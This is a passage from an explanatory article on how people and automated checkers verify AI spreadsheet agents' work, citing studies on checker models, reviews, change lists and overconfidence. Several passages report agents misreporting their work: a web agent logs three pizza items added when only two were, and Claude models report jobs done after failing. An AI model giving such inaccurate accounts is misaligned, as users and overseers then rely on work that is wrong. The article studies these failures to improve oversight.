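That is a real gain, but the checker's approval adds little information. The checker approved 389 workbooks, 32 of which were wrong. A workbook had a 90% chance of being right before the check and a 92% chance after approval.

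Dastidar also gives a formula for when such a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of work that is right at the start, *c* the share of errors the checker catches, and *r* the share of those that the agent repairs. Let *f* be the share of correct work that the checker wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms that lead the agent to break something. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *r* − *p* × *f* × *b*

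For Leni this is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 points, with no loss to subtract. If the checker had wrongly flagged 5% of the good workbooks and the agent had broken half of those, the loss would have been about 2.3 points, so the check would have made the agent worse overall.

*FormaFin* (2026) reports far better error detection on a narrower task. A small model turns the clauses of financial covenants, the conditions attached to a loan, into formulas, which the system uses to check other models' answers. The system caught 95.6% of a leading commercial model's errors and at least 98% of the open models' errors. The answers it accepted were at least 99% correct, even when they came from a model that got only 24% of the questions right.

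The difference from Leni's 20% is probably due to the questions. A covenant spells out the calculation, but with a request from an Excel forum, the checker may have to guess what the user wanted.

When an agent is accurate, a checker's false alarms can outnumber the errors it catches. Suppose an agent gets 970 of 1,000 answers right. A checker that catches 95.6% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would flag about 29 wrong answers and 48 right ones. *FormaFin* cut its false alarm rate to 0.8% or less by using only clauses for which two separately generated formulas provably agreed. These clauses covered 89% of the questions.

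### Rerunning the agent or asking a second model

Running the same agent again helps catch errors that vary between runs. If one run gives $3.55 and another gives $3.71, the user knows that something needs checking. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because agents often fail the same question every time.

Asking the agent to review its own work is also a weak check. When Leni replaced its small checker with Opus 4.6, the model that had edited the workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Leni ran this comparison only once. It also didn't try a different large model, so the small checker's advantage may come from its training rather than its independence from the agent.

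*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested independence more directly, though on code, tutorials and presentation scripts instead of tables. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 of these, and each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Starting a fresh session made no significant difference either. In Song's earlier work, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

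ICAEW's *How to build macros in Copilot for Excel* is more optimistic. It suggests asking ChatGPT or Claude to check Copilot's work, after which the user can be "quite confident" about the result. Song's mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, which doesn't justify much confidence, although a macro that crashes is easier to diagnose than most faults in a table.

Strong models make mostly different mistakes as reviewers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was too strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Combining several reviewers therefore finds more errors but also produces more false alarms.

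Models can be poor at finding and fixing the errors that matter most in tables. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately added errors to a table of facts taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model missed two swapped columns and swapped rows, 40 wrong cells in all, and cited page numbers as the source of the wrong entries. Models in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) rarely flagged correct statements as wrong, but they struggled to locate and correct the errors in faulty ones. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Opus 4.6 fully repaired only 12% of the faulty workbooks.

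Specific criteria seem to help a model catch mistakes. In *MBABench* (2026), a language model graded finance workbooks against written criteria, and its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert judgements. For instance, it caught typed-in values that should have depended on the financial model's start date. A user can do something similar by asking "Does every total include all 12 months?" instead of "Is this right?"

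### A list of every changed cell

Many agents describe what they have done, but the description can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies. In one, a web agent ordering a pizza logged that it had added three items to the cart. Only two had been added, but the participant believed the log.

It is safer to have a program compare the file before and after the agent's work:

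```python
before.compare(after)   # needs the same rows and columns in both versions
```

For the sorted taxi fares, this prints two changes that nobody asked for, R001 from $18.50 to $28.75 and R003 from $28.75 to $18.50. So a list of changes can expose a fault that passes the range check, the row count and the control total. In a workbook, the program should compare the formulas as well as the values, or it will miss a formula that the agent has replaced with its current result.

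The list of changed values omits any error that the agent left alone, such as a fare of −1 that was already in the data. It also doesn't include the reasons for the changes. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) showed eight people an early prototype that highlighted every changed cell, and the participants said this wasn't enough to check the logic. Clicking through the formulas in a large range was impractical.

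### Do checking tools make people more accurate?

Researchers at Microsoft coined the word "co-audit" for tools that help a person check AI output. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes two for spreadsheets. One translates the generated code back into plain steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, the tool might show "column sales divided by 12", and the user can see whether that is what they meant. The other, ColDeco, splits a long calculation into helper columns and groups the rows that the program handles the same way. In a column of people's initials, for example, it separates the rows that work from those that wrongly come out blank, so the user doesn't have to read them all.

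These ideas are sensible, but experiments have found little improvement in the finished work. Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each important step, explains it, and lets the user correct it. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that asks questions and gets its plan approved before it touches the workbook. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reorganised a web agent's log around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

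| Experiment | People | Effect on results | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabouri and colleagues, stepwise approval | 16 | 53% of requirements met, 50% without; 2.12 problems noticed, 1.75 without | Shorter prompts, more trust |
| Kumar and colleagues, approved plan | 24 | No notable difference | 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8, fewer later corrections |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reorganised log | 12 | No meaningful gain in accuracy | Errors found faster, more confidence when people missed them |

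These experiments are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The planning experiment also used open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a film, so it couldn't measure how many errors people caught. Its participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, which suggests people will supply missing information if an agent asks for it. But only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan they saw.

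More worryingly, a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. One PISTA user trusted the agent more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. When people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

### Why people stop checking too soon

People trusted their own spreadsheets too much long before they had agents. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes an experiment in which 86% of the students working alone made an error, although most thought they were unlikely to have done so. After one class saw these results, well over half of those who had worked alone still raised their hands when asked who thought they had got it right.

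In a second experiment, Panko told some students how many earlier participants had failed. A quarter of them (about seven of 28) then built both of their spreadsheets correctly, compared with 7% of those who got no warning (about two of 27). With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Panko also cites a study in which people were most confident in long, neatly formatted spreadsheets, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. An agent can produce such a spreadsheet in minutes. It may also report that the job is done when it isn't, as Claude models did after most of their failures in Microsoft's workbook test. A trainer quoted in ICAEW's *AI in Excel the pros and cons* advises users to triple-check before believing an agent's report of success.

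Thorne's 2024 paper uses two terms for this kind of misplaced trust. "Magical thinking" includes the belief that AI is never wrong, and "reification" means treating a system's output as unquestionable truth. Thorne's starkest example predates generative AI. Errors in the British Post Office's accounting software led it to prosecute more than 900 people who ran its branches. Thorne proposes judging a generated formula by whether users can follow its logic and whether it is consistently accurate, but didn't test whether this leads people to trust the right formulas.

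### What checking costs

Automatic checks such as row counts and control totals take seconds, and the same few lines of code work on next month's file. Model reviewers use more compute. In one task from *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini had to put a middle initial in a cell. A reviewer rejected its first two attempts and accepted the third, which was right. This used about 51,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for the unchecked run, which failed. Doubling the tokens used on a small task is usually worth it for a correct answer, but this is a single example.

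Checking an agent's work mainly takes human time. Vals AI estimated that an expert needs at least five hours to build a financial model that an agent builds in about 30 minutes. If reviewing the agent's model takes the expert longer than building one, the agent hasn't saved the expert any time.

At the software inspectors' pace of 100 lines an hour, one person could review about 500 different formulas in those five hours. A team of three reviewing together could cover about 167 in five hours of combined work. One person would need less than ten minutes for an ordinary office workbook with 14 different formulas, but about 22 hours for one of the large financing models from the old audits, which had 2,182. That model would take a team of three about 65 hours of combined work. These figures are rough because nobody has established the right pace for reviewing spreadsheets.

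This comparison is slightly unfair to agents, because people's workbooks need testing too. Panko thinks testing should take 20% to 40% of the total effort, which would add 1.3 to 3.3 hours to a five-hour job. Few people do nearly that much. A company that has never tested its own workbooks will therefore see reviewing an agent's work as a new task, although it should have been doing much of that checking already.

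When a full review is impractical, ICAEW recommends concentrating on the cells that drive the important results. In the taxi company's forecast, that means comparing five typed-in assumptions with their sources before reading any formulas. This takes a few minutes and would catch the 5% commission that doubled the profit.
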